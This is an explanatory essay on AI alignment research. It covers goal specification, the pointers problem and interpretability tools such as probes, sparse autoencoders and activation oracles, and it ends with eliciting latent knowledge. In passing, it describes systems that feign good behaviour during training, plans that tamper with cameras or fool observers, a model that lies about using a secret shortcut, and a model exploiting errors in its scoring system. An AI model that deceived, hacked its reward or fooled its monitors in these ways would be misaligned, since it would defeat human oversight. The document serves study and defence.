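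This is an advance on 2006, when Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about molecular smiley faces. Care-home staff could now use a language model to score each of the robot's plans before the robot acts. A plan to make residents feel like a nuisance would score badly, regardless of what the residents said at bedtime.

Bensinger replied that a short program could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and that nobody thinks this solves the problem. The comparison understates what a language model can do, since it can assess plans all day and read every detail of each one. But the harder problem, which Soares raised, is that the model's scores have to stay accurate when a powerful system searches for plans that score well.

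Suppose the language model gives a top score to one harmful plan in every 10,000. If the robot considers ten plans, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a mistake. If it considers 100,000, it will find about ten and prefer them to any good plan with a slightly lower score. A scorer as reliable as a sensible person might therefore be good enough for a robot that considers ten plans but dangerous for one that considers 100,000.

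### Correcting beliefs and correcting goals

Yudkowsky replied that getting something into a system's predictions is different from getting it into the system's preferences. He said he had expected since 1996 that a superintelligence could predict what people approve of. He compared celebrating better predictions to celebrating smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, since the bearings were never the main difficulty.

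Bensinger explained why preferences should be harder to get right than beliefs. If a care-home robot wrongly believes that a resident wakes at six, its rounds go badly and training corrects the belief. Poor reasoning about one subject also tends to cause errors in others, so training favours accurate beliefs across many subjects. But a robot that wants residents to say "I'm fine" can predict their behaviour just as well as one that wants them to be content, so improving its predictions doesn't correct its goal.

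A critic answered that training can correct anything the designers reward. If they reward the robot for comforting residents in thousands of varied cases, the wrong preference reduces its reward as much as a false belief would. The critic is right when the wrong preference leads to worse behaviour in training. Bensinger replied that a system with another goal might work out that behaving well serves that goal for now, and so earn the same rewards. Designers also can't reward good behaviour in situations they never create or can't judge.

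Another participant in the debate pointed out that a better world model doesn't settle whether a system pursues the right goal, because it makes wrong goals easier to specify too. Suppose the robot would need 60 bits to specify "content" as its goal and 55 to specify "says she's fine". After it learns more about people, it needs only 20 and 15. If both goals earn the same reward, and each extra bit halves a goal's chance of being learned, the robot is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to learn the wrong goal as the right one, both before and after.

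Some of the disagreement comes from using "human values" in two ways. The phrase can mean the judgements people make now, which GPT-4 could report fairly well, or what people would conclude if they knew more and had thought for much longer, which Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. Whether a resident is content this morning is a matter of ordinary judgement, but people might change their minds after years of argument about whether a resident whom a drug keeps cheerful has a good life.

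Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, and for a care-home robot he seems right. But MIRI was mainly concerned with systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future, where small errors could matter enormously.

Both sides agree that an advanced system would know what people mean by happiness, and that this knowledge alone wouldn't make the system pursue it. They disagree about whether ordinary training would reliably make it do so, and whether human-level judgements would hold up under a powerful search. Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't also have them. Neither GPT-4's answers nor the arguments about it can establish that.

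### The pointers problem

Even designers who could set a system's goal directly would have to say which part of its world model the goal refers to. Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). A daughter wants her mother to be happy, and doesn't merely want to believe that she is. But happiness is a latent variable in the daughter's own model of the world. If she were a perfect reasoner, she would rate an action a by

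value of a = Σ_z P(z | a) u(z)

where z is a possible state of her model's latent variables and u(z) is how much she values it. The formula refers to z throughout, so it means nothing to a machine whose model contains no z.

Wentworth's most extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to actually be happy, but ghosts may not exist, so the machine may have nothing to make happy.

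Training the robot on the daughter's choices avoids the question, but her choices reflect only her estimate of her mother's happiness. Suppose the robot sends her photographs and asks which of two care plans she prefers. With regular company, her mother is content on 80% of days and looks content in 70% of the photographs. With a sedative, her mother is content on 30% of days but looks content in 95% of the photographs. If the daughter sees only the photographs, she will choose the sedative. The robot also can't learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people she can't affect, although she may value it a great deal.

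Wentworth thinks this leaves the machine with two bad options. If it uses the daughter's model of the world, it inherits her mistakes. If it uses its own, her word "happy" may not correspond to anything in it. His later work with Lorell on natural latents partly addresses the second problem by giving conditions under which one agent's latent variable determines another's. But even if a matching concept exists, designers still have to find it and connect the system's goal to it.

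### Defining a goal on the learned model

In his 2011 paper, Hibbard proposed a way to make that connection. He was responding to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had imagined a *delusion box* that lets an agent alter what it observes. An agent that values its observations would use the box to show itself perfect results. Hibbard thought his own motives worked differently. He cared about his dogs' happiness. He couldn't see or hear them in the kitchen but judged that they were reasonably happy there, and a film about happy dogs wouldn't have changed that judgement.

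His agent first learns a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and u_q measures how good that history is. The agent therefore values what its model infers about the world, rather than the images from its sensors.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent can see a switch and scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the next setting. The switch keeps its setting for four steps and is then set at random. An agent that watches the switch can predict three steps in four and guess the other, averaging (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that uses the delusion box no longer sees the real switch, so it can only guess and averages 0.5. The agent therefore does better to leave the box alone. He acknowledged that two examples don't prove the general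 case. Both examples also reward the agent for predicting something it can't change, whereas a care-home robot can change how residents feel.

The main difficulty is matching the designers' description to the right part of the learned model. In Hibbard's other example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", and only one variable fits. A robot's model might contain thousands of hidden variables, and "the resident is happy" might match none of them, or might match both a variable for "no trouble" and one for "content". Hibbard assumed that there would be a way to match them.

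### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed using interpretability to do the matching. He assumed that a trained system would contain a suitable human concept and a general-purpose search, a process that can take almost any goal and look for ways to achieve it. Researchers would find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. In the care home, they would disconnect "rounds completed" from the robot's planner and connect "residents are content" instead.

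If this worked, designers would no longer have to hope that training produced the goal they chose, but they would still have to choose the right one. Wentworth didn't think the method was reliable enough for a superintelligence, and he expected that researchers would have to repeat the rewiring during training. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to find in a system than "human values". *The pointer resolution problem* notes that the concept might also be too vague to serve as a goal.

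A bigger difficulty is that the system's search may work only for its original goal. One critic pointed out in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that a system can't check 10¹⁰⁰ plans with 10¹⁵ calculations, so it needs shortcuts to decide which plans to consider. Those shortcuts may depend on the original goal. A chess program's rules for recognising winning positions would be little use if its new goal were to have as many pawns as possible. A robot that had learned to consider only quick visits might never consider sitting with a resident for an hour, even after researchers changed its goal.

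Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide wherever the destination is. People can also plan for very different tasks in the same job. His reply is plausible for some shortcuts, but we would need experiments to find out how many of a trained system's shortcuts are like this.

### Moving the cheese

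*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked inside a network that had learned to reach cheese in a maze. The network had 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

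The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 test mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separated at some point. A formula using three distances, such as the straight-line distance to the cheese from where the routes separated, predicted where the network would go with 82.4% accuracy. The goal it pursued therefore depended partly on the maze, which doesn't fit the idea that it had a single fixed goal.

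About halfway through the network, the activation consisted of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high values tracked the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 grids with those the network produced for another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

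The researchers then set one number in one grid to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this control by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.65 would mean only about a 1% chance of taking the whole path without a wrong move. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network probably tracked the cheese in other ways too.

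Mini and colleagues describe the 11 grids as representing a goal. But the edits may have changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, without changing its goal. Someone who is wrongly told that the cheese has moved will also walk to a new place, but will still want cheese. Retargeting the search would mean getting the network to look for something else.

### From a plan to a concept of happiness

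Work on the puzzle game Sokoban is closer to Wentworth's assumption about search. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a model of its rules. They fitted linear probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it.

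Together, the readings showed a plan before the agent carried it out. The network extended and revised this plan over several rounds of computation. The researchers could get the agent to follow a different route by adding to the network's activations the probes' directions for that route.

This is better evidence against Brooks than the experiment by Richens and colleagues, whose agents planned with explicit world models by design. It also shows that training can produce something like a search. But the Sokoban network was trained only to put boxes on targets, so the experiment doesn't show that its search would work for another goal.

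Cheese and boxes are also much easier to find than happiness, because they are visible and occupy particular squares that researchers can check. A resident's contentment is hidden and comes in degrees, and even people who know her well can disagree about it. Claude's emotion vectors are more closely related to happiness, but the steering experiments with them didn't test whether Claude pursues a user's happiness as a goal.

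A similar experiment on the care-home robot could test that. Researchers would need to find where the robot represents how content a resident will be under each plan and how long each plan will take. They could then raise the predicted contentment for one plan while holding the robot's predictions about its rounds fixed. If the robot switched to that plan, the resident's contentment would matter to its choice in its own right. If it didn't switch, the robot was probably using her mood only to predict its rounds. The result would mean little unless the researchers could show that they had changed the robot's representation of contentment rather than sedation.

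## Which tools read a system's concepts, and how reliable are they?

Suppose a care home uses a language model to summarise residents' messages for their families. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations along which messages from happy residents score higher than those from unhappy residents, and they want to label it "this person is happy". But happy residents also tend to use more exclamation marks, thank people more and say more often that they're happy, and the direction might track any of these instead. Several tools can help researchers check what it tracks, but all of them can give misleading results.

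### Probes

A linear probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples. Suppose 80 of 100 happy messages contain an exclamation mark, but only 10 of 100 unhappy ones do. A program that checks only for exclamation marks will sort 85% of the messages correctly. A probe that scores 88% may be detecting little more than exclamation marks, which is why Garg recommends comparing probes with simple features of the text.

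John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another control in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If a probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, it is good at memorising, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

A probe can pass both checks and still detect something the model doesn't use. A language model represents punctuation and politeness because they help it predict text, but they may not affect its estimate of a resident's mood. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues examined likewise relied partly on features that hardly affected the model's answers.

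Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built a sad–happy probe for each of eight open models, along with probes for interest, focus and impulsivity. Each model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions, once when told to be sad and once when told to be happy. The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers, adjusted for how much each activation value varied within the sets. To check the probes, they had the models write new replies under instructions such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible", then deleted the instruction and used the probes to score the replies. The scores differed significantly, and in the expected direction, in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and concept.

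This is a good check that the probes work on new text. But replies written in the happiest way possible probably contain many exclamation marks, so a probe that only detects exclamation marks might have passed too.

Probes are still hard to beat when researchers know which concept they are looking for and have well-labeled examples. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained linear probes to detect harmful requests. The probes were almost always right, even on kinds of request that weren't in the training data.

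### Steering

Steering can show that a direction affects what the model does. Martorell and Bianchi steered their models along the probe directions, then had a separate judge model compare pairs of replies to pick the one steered towards a concept such as happiness. The judge was right 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the concept.

They also had the models rate their own states from 0 to 9, and steering moved the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. For the two smallest LLaMA models, they repeated the steering with 20 random directions of the same size. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all the random ones in only four of eight cases. Steering in an arbitrary direction can therefore change a model's answer too, so a steering result is hard to interpret without this comparison.

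Side effects are another problem, because pushing along one direction also changes whatever overlaps with it. This happened with Holmov and colleagues' edits to a user's attributes and with the strong "blissful" steering that made Claude describe fraud as heartwarming.

Even clean steering shows only that a direction influences the model's output, not what the direction represents. Suppose the direction tracks exclamation marks. Steering along it would add exclamation marks to the model's replies, and the rest of the wording would probably become more cheerful to match. A judge would call the replies happier, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the direction represents happiness.

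To avoid this, researchers can look for an effect that the rival explanation doesn't predict. For example, they could steer the model along the direction while it processes a message about a resident's sleepless nights, then ask it whether her daughter should phone. Steering should make the model less likely to recommend a call if the direction represents the resident's happiness, but if it represents exclamation marks, the advice should stay much the same, even if the wording becomes livelier.

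### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for concepts without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, fᵢ is how strongly that item is active (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

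‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many items, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose x = (3, 4) and b is zero. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct x exactly with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The single direction (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs x exactly, with strength 5 and a penalty of 5λ, so training favours it. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest items for each activation.

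Researchers hope that each item will match one concept, so that "happy" and "exclamation mark" end up as separate items, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that items are named only after training, when a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate an item most and notes what they have in common. If those inputs are effusive thank-you letters, "happiness", "gratitude" and "exclamation marks" would all be reasonable names.

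Four studies from early 2025 were discouraging:

- Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on dictionary items for 113 datasets, under conditions where they expected sparse autoencoders to help, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Adding these probes to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.
- AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared methods on two Gemma models. Taking the difference between two average activations was much better than sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts. For changing the model's behaviour, simply telling it what to do in the prompt beat every steering method.
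- Google DeepMind's team found that probes on a few dictionary items did clearly worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar harmful requests. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.
- Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. In many settings, the standard automated test rated the items about as interpretable as those from trained networks.

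Defenders replied to most of this. Dana Arad and colleagues pointed out that some items respond to a concept in the input while others affect the output, and steering needs the second kind. When they selected items by their effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that the negative results concern concepts researchers already know, whereas sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown ones. Heap and colleagues recommended routine comparisons with random networks and better measures of how abstract the items are, but they didn't conclude that the dictionaries are worthless.

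These replies are reasonable, but they don't help much with happiness, because researchers can already name and label it. For the residents' messages, an ordinary probe is the better detector. A sparse autoencoder could still reveal a rival explanation that nobody had considered, for example by finding an item for messages in which people try to reassure their relatives.

### Decoders that answer in words

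A newer group of tools produces text instead of scores. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and after the oracle's second layer the researchers add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction rescales v to length one, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the added vector the same length as h. The oracle can then answer a question such as "Is this person happy?" in ordinary words. It learns this from about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and exercises in predicting the words before or after the recorded ones.

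One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word wasn't in the text the models had read, so the oracle can't have found it by reconstructing that text.

The oracle may partly reconstruct a resident's message, such as "Lovely day, thank you so much!!", from the activation and then assess that text. Researchers call this problem *text inversion*. The answer would be sensible, but it would be the oracle's assessment of the message, and the original model might never have made one.

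Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracle also often guesses when its confidence is low, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made the answers more specific, partly by training on questions that are hard to answer from the text alone, but their oracles still hallucinated frequently. Asking several times helps filter out random guesses. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Even then, ten answers based on the same reconstructed message would agree and could all be misleading.

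Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles further on specific tasks, but these oracles never consistently beat simple linear probes. They recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model changed its answer halfway through a problem.

Another type of decoder is designed to reveal what each answer is based on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder to reduce each token's activation to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A separate decoder answers questions from those concepts alone. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

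The researchers tested this on a model that had received the answer to a maths question as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model directly, it tended to claim falsely that it had used a clever trick. The decoder often revealed the shortcut, but it did so best without the 16-concept limit, and removing that limit also removed the list of concepts that people could inspect.

The list can also look more informative than it is. When the model refused harmful requests, its answers usually mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept with a legal label was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases, which Huang and colleagues treat as independent support. But the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many prompts unrelated to the law. They have better evidence that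 the model confuses decimals with dates when it ranks 9.11 above 9.9, because earlier researchers corrected this mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates.

In the same study, sparse autoencoders did better than the new encoder in one respect. When the researchers added a known concept to the model's activations, the sparse autoencoder's dictionary more often contained items directly related to that concept.

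### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which are scarce for a model's internal states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for such answers by training two networks together. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reward increases with the accuracy of the reconstruction. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

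The method helped Anthropic investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They then found translated questions paired with untranslated answers.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable. These patterns are of limited use for checking whether a model represents happiness. A general claim like "a warm, cheerful message" tends to be right, but it would be right whether the model represented the resident's mood or only her tone.

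Editing a description provides a stronger test. Claude was asked for an odd number but also told in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered Claude along the difference between the two. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it can't have worked simply by making a word in the description more likely. Researchers could similarly change "happy" to "putting on a brave face" and see whether the model's advice to the daughter changed.

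Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared these descriptions with sparse autoencoders in an audit, where an AI investigator had to find out why a model did odd things, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Documents about an invented research paper had taught the model that such habits exploit errors in the scoring system used to train it. Investigators with the descriptions could discover this without seeing the training data. The sparse autoencoders, trained only on general text, didn't reliably help because they had an item for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring system. In earlier work, investigators had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model.

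*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) scores such descriptions with a grader that is told to ignore claims it can't check, including claims about subtext or the model's inner state. A high score therefore shows that the descriptions fit the text, but it isn't evidence for a claim such as "the model suspects that she is lonely".

### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, takes a different approach. It looks for the representations that a model could put into words, using a method called the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J, which they use to score every word in the model's vocabulary:

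scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

h is the activation, norm rescales the result, W is the model's own conversion from its final layer to word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the activation would make the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across texts. The effect is averaged because in a single text it would also depend on what the model was doing there.

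When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before Claude said it. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, Claude said "rugby" instead. Over many such swaps, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

They then split representations of whole concepts into the part that the lens could read and the remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. A probe for happiness could therefore be accurate because of information that the model can barely report.

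Some results resemble the residents' case. In nine prompts, a user mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Words such as "sorry", "grief" and "sympathy" appeared at or near the top of the lens's output while the model was still reading the prompt, more so after assistant training than before. This shows the model had registered the loss. But "sorry" is also the start of a polite reply, so these words may reflect what the model was preparing to say as much as any judgement about how the user felt.

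A missing word is even harder to interpret. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers had asked when the events took place. A model could similarly consider a resident's happiness when giving advice without "happy" appearing in the lens. The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, which leaves out phrases such as "putting on a brave face". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes an extension that computes a direction for a longer phrase and compares it with the activation.

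### Asking the model

The easiest approach is to ask the model. Martorell and Bianchi tested how well models' answers match their internal states in 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. After every turn, they asked the model how happy it was, from 0 to 9, and compared the rating with the sad–happy probe's readings before and after the question. They then removed the question so that it wouldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

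The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Across the four concepts, in the cases with a significant positive link, the probe score from before the question explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the later score explained 13.6%. The question shifted the probe score by about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much, so almost any interruption may disturb what researchers are trying to measure.

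The ratings weren't specific either. In one LLaMA model, the happiness rating was much more closely linked to the interest probe than to the happiness probe. Ratings also changed little when the model was asked how happy the *user* seemed, which suggests that such a rating is poor evidence of how the model represents a particular resident. None of this improved with size, but the largest model had only 27 billion parameters, so today's strongest models may do better. The comparison also assumes that the probes measure the right states.

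Models can sometimes report accurately on their internal states. In the Jacobian lens study, researchers added the direction for "lightning" while Claude read a question about its thoughts, and Claude reported noticing lightning. This shows that the model can put a particular signal into words, but not that the signal represents lightning itself rather than the word "lightning".

### Happiness or exclamation marks?

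Researchers can test what the direction in the residents' messages tracks by writing new messages that should score differently under each explanation. They know the right answer because they decide how each resident feels. Checking a reading is harder when nobody knows the answer. The table shows what a direction for each property should score.

| Message | Happiness | Exclamation marks | Polite words | Claimed happiness |
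|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The lift's broken again!!" | Low | High | Low | Low |
| "Thank you so much for asking. I haven't slept since the funeral." | Low | Low | High | Low |
| "I'm happy enough. I've stopped going down to dinner." | Low | Low | Low | High |
| "I was in the garden till dark and forgot about supper." | High | Low | Low | Low |

A probe produces the scores. Researchers would need to test many messages of each kind, on varied subjects, because the probe's direction might otherwise pass by tracking a subject, such as gardens, instead of the intended concept.

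The probe's direction may track both exclamation marks and happiness. Suppose the direction is v = 0.8e + 0.6u, where e tracks exclamation marks, u tracks happiness, and the two are at right angles. If the lift message lies 5 units along e and none along u, it scores 4. If the garden message lies 5 units along u and none along e, it scores 3. With a cut-off of 2, the probe would call both residents happy. Researchers might find e with a sparse autoencoder or by training a second probe to detect exclamation marks. Once they remove e from v, the lift message scores 0 and the garden message still scores 3.

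Researchers would then use steering to test whether the remaining direction affects what the model does. They would increase the model's activation along that direction while it reads the message about dinner, and check whether it becomes less likely to suggest a visit than it does with equally strong pushes along e and along random directions.

Telling happiness from claimed happiness takes more care, because most people who say they're happy mean it. The researchers could write two messages that both say "I'm happy enough" and differ only in what follows, with skipped dinners in one and a new friend at the next table in the other. A direction that tracks the resident's claim should give both messages the same score. The Jacobian lens could show whether words such as "worried" appear as the model reads about the skipped dinners. The researchers could also ask the model what the resident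 says about her mood and how she is really doing, as long as they record the activations first.

A decoder is most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody has listed. If its descriptions of the high-scoring messages keep mentioning a parent reassuring a child, the researchers should write more messages in which some parents are reassuring but miserable, and others are happy but complain a lot.

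## How could people check that a reading is true?

Test messages with known answers don't help when a system has worked out something about the world that people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. They asked how to train a model to report what it has worked out, even when its trainers can't tell whether the report is correct.

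### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI system that operates the locks and machines of a vault protecting a diamond. The system's main part is a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would rate highly.

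Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have taken the swap or the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations.

Suppose a care home chose its care plans in the same way. For each plan, a system predicts what the cameras and microphones will record, and families pick the plan whose predicted recordings show the happiest-looking residents. One plan brings in more visitors, while another frightens residents into smiling and chatting whenever a camera is on. Residents seem content in every recording under both plans. Christiano and colleagues mention a similar case, in which the people on camera are actors trained to look happy.

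More sensors would help, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the predictor whether the residents are content.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

To make this possible, they add a *reporter*, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in words. The obvious way to train the reporter is to use cases that people can label with confidence, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in cases they can't. This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter.

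A *direct translator* answers from what the predictor represents. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond's location and converts it into one of those descriptions. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and recordings alone.

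| Case | Staff label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| She laughs with her daughter | Content | Content | Content |
| She cries at breakfast | Not content | Not content | Not content |
| She smiles from fear, and staff can tell | Not content | Not content | Not content |
| She smiles from fear, and nobody could tell | None | Not content | Content |

As with the two classifiers in HappyFaces, the labels can't determine which reporter the training produces. Labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set these mistakes aside, which is reasonable when the labels are about a diamond, but people often mislabel happiness.

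They also consider only questions with a clear right answer. They think this may be enough for safety, because by the time it is unclear whether people are happy, something has already gone wrong. This is less reassuring in a care home, where it is often unclear, even on an ordinary morning, whether a sedated resident is content. Still, a reporter that couldn't recognise the frightened residents wouldn't help with the harder cases either.

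### Stronger human helpers

Christiano and colleagues tested each proposal by trying to imagine a situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce the human simulator. They used this strict standard because they wanted a method that would keep working as AI systems became far more capable than people.

Some proposals try to create labels that a human simulator would get wrong. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage herself. In the care home, a nurse could secretly ask some residents to act happy on bad days. A reporter that copied the observers would call these residents content, contradicting the nurse's labels. But a reporter could match her labels by simulating a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and that reporter would still miss any other trick.

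AI assistants could help people understand more, for instance by researching how fear affects people's voices. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and do this well. Their counterexample is that training a network may discover patterns much more efficiently than research that people can follow. The predictor could then rely on patterns that the assistants hadn't found, and a reporter that simulated the best-informed people would miss any deception that used those patterns.

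People could instead adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the recordings. That would close the gap in knowledge, but the model might contain nothing that people recognise as a resident or as contentment. In that case, they could use it to predict recordings but not to label anyone as content.

### Penalising the human simulator

Because the labels can't separate the two reporters, the other proposals add a penalty during training that should fall more heavily on the human simulator.

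One possible penalty is for complexity. A human simulator has to include a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator is more like a dictionary. If the simulator takes 1,000 pages to describe and the translator takes 200, the penalty favours the translator. But the translator's length depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor represents the care home atom by atom, the instructions for finding a contented woman among the atoms might take 5,000 pages, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

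A penalty for computation should also favour the direct translator, which can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reproduce human reasoning for every question. Here too, if the predictor is large enough, looking things up could take more computation than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive, because with carefully chosen training cases, simulating human reasoning might take enough computation that the penalty still favours the direct translator.

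Designers could also penalise a reporter for using anything the predictor calculates late. This would count against the human simulator, which needs the camera footage, because the predictor has to calculate how residents feel before it can calculate what the cameras will show. But the predictor may sometimes calculate what people will believe before it calculates what is true. Suppose a plan starts by training residents to smile whatever happens. That already makes it certain that staff will think the residents are content, even if the predictor hasn't yet calculated whether they will be. A reporter penalised for using later calculations could answer "content" at that point.

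A fourth penalty would apply to reporters that work with many predictors. A direct translator, like a dictionary for one language, would produce nonsense if researchers connected it to a different predictor, but a human simulator would work with any predictor that produces recordings. A human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it was connected to and answering sensibly only for the right one. This check would be simple if the predictor had a short description, as a simulation of atoms might, since all atoms follow the same few laws.

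Finally, people could check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across cases. Suppose two plans are almost identical, but under one, a resident's fear shows briefly on camera. A reporter that mentions fear only in that case is probably simulating a person. But training could produce a reporter whose answers pass every consistency check people know how to make. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter always exists, but they aren't sure it would be easier to learn than the direct translator, and they call this argument far from watertight.

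These counterexamples show that none of the proposals is guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often training would go wrong in practice. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

### What correct feedback can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. If the care-planning system mistakenly infers that a resident is content, "content" is an honest answer but not a truthful one. People who want to trust a reading therefore need to check both whether it matches what the system represents and whether that representation is correct.

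The theorem covers training that rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess, and that does not distinguish between agents that do equally well. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, training may still produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe.

A companion theorem is more discouraging for checking readings of happiness. It shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every agent that performs as well as possible in all circumstances will report the evaluator's beliefs instead of its own. A nurse who mistakes polite smiles for contentment makes this kind of mistake.

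Real training favours some equally good solutions over others, as with the bias towards simple rules that Mingard and colleagues measured. So the first theorem rules out certainty that an agent is honest, but it doesn't establish how likely honesty is. It also applies only to training that depends on the agent's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to give feedback on the agent's internal processes. They assume throughout that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address how to match "content" to something in an unfamiliar model.

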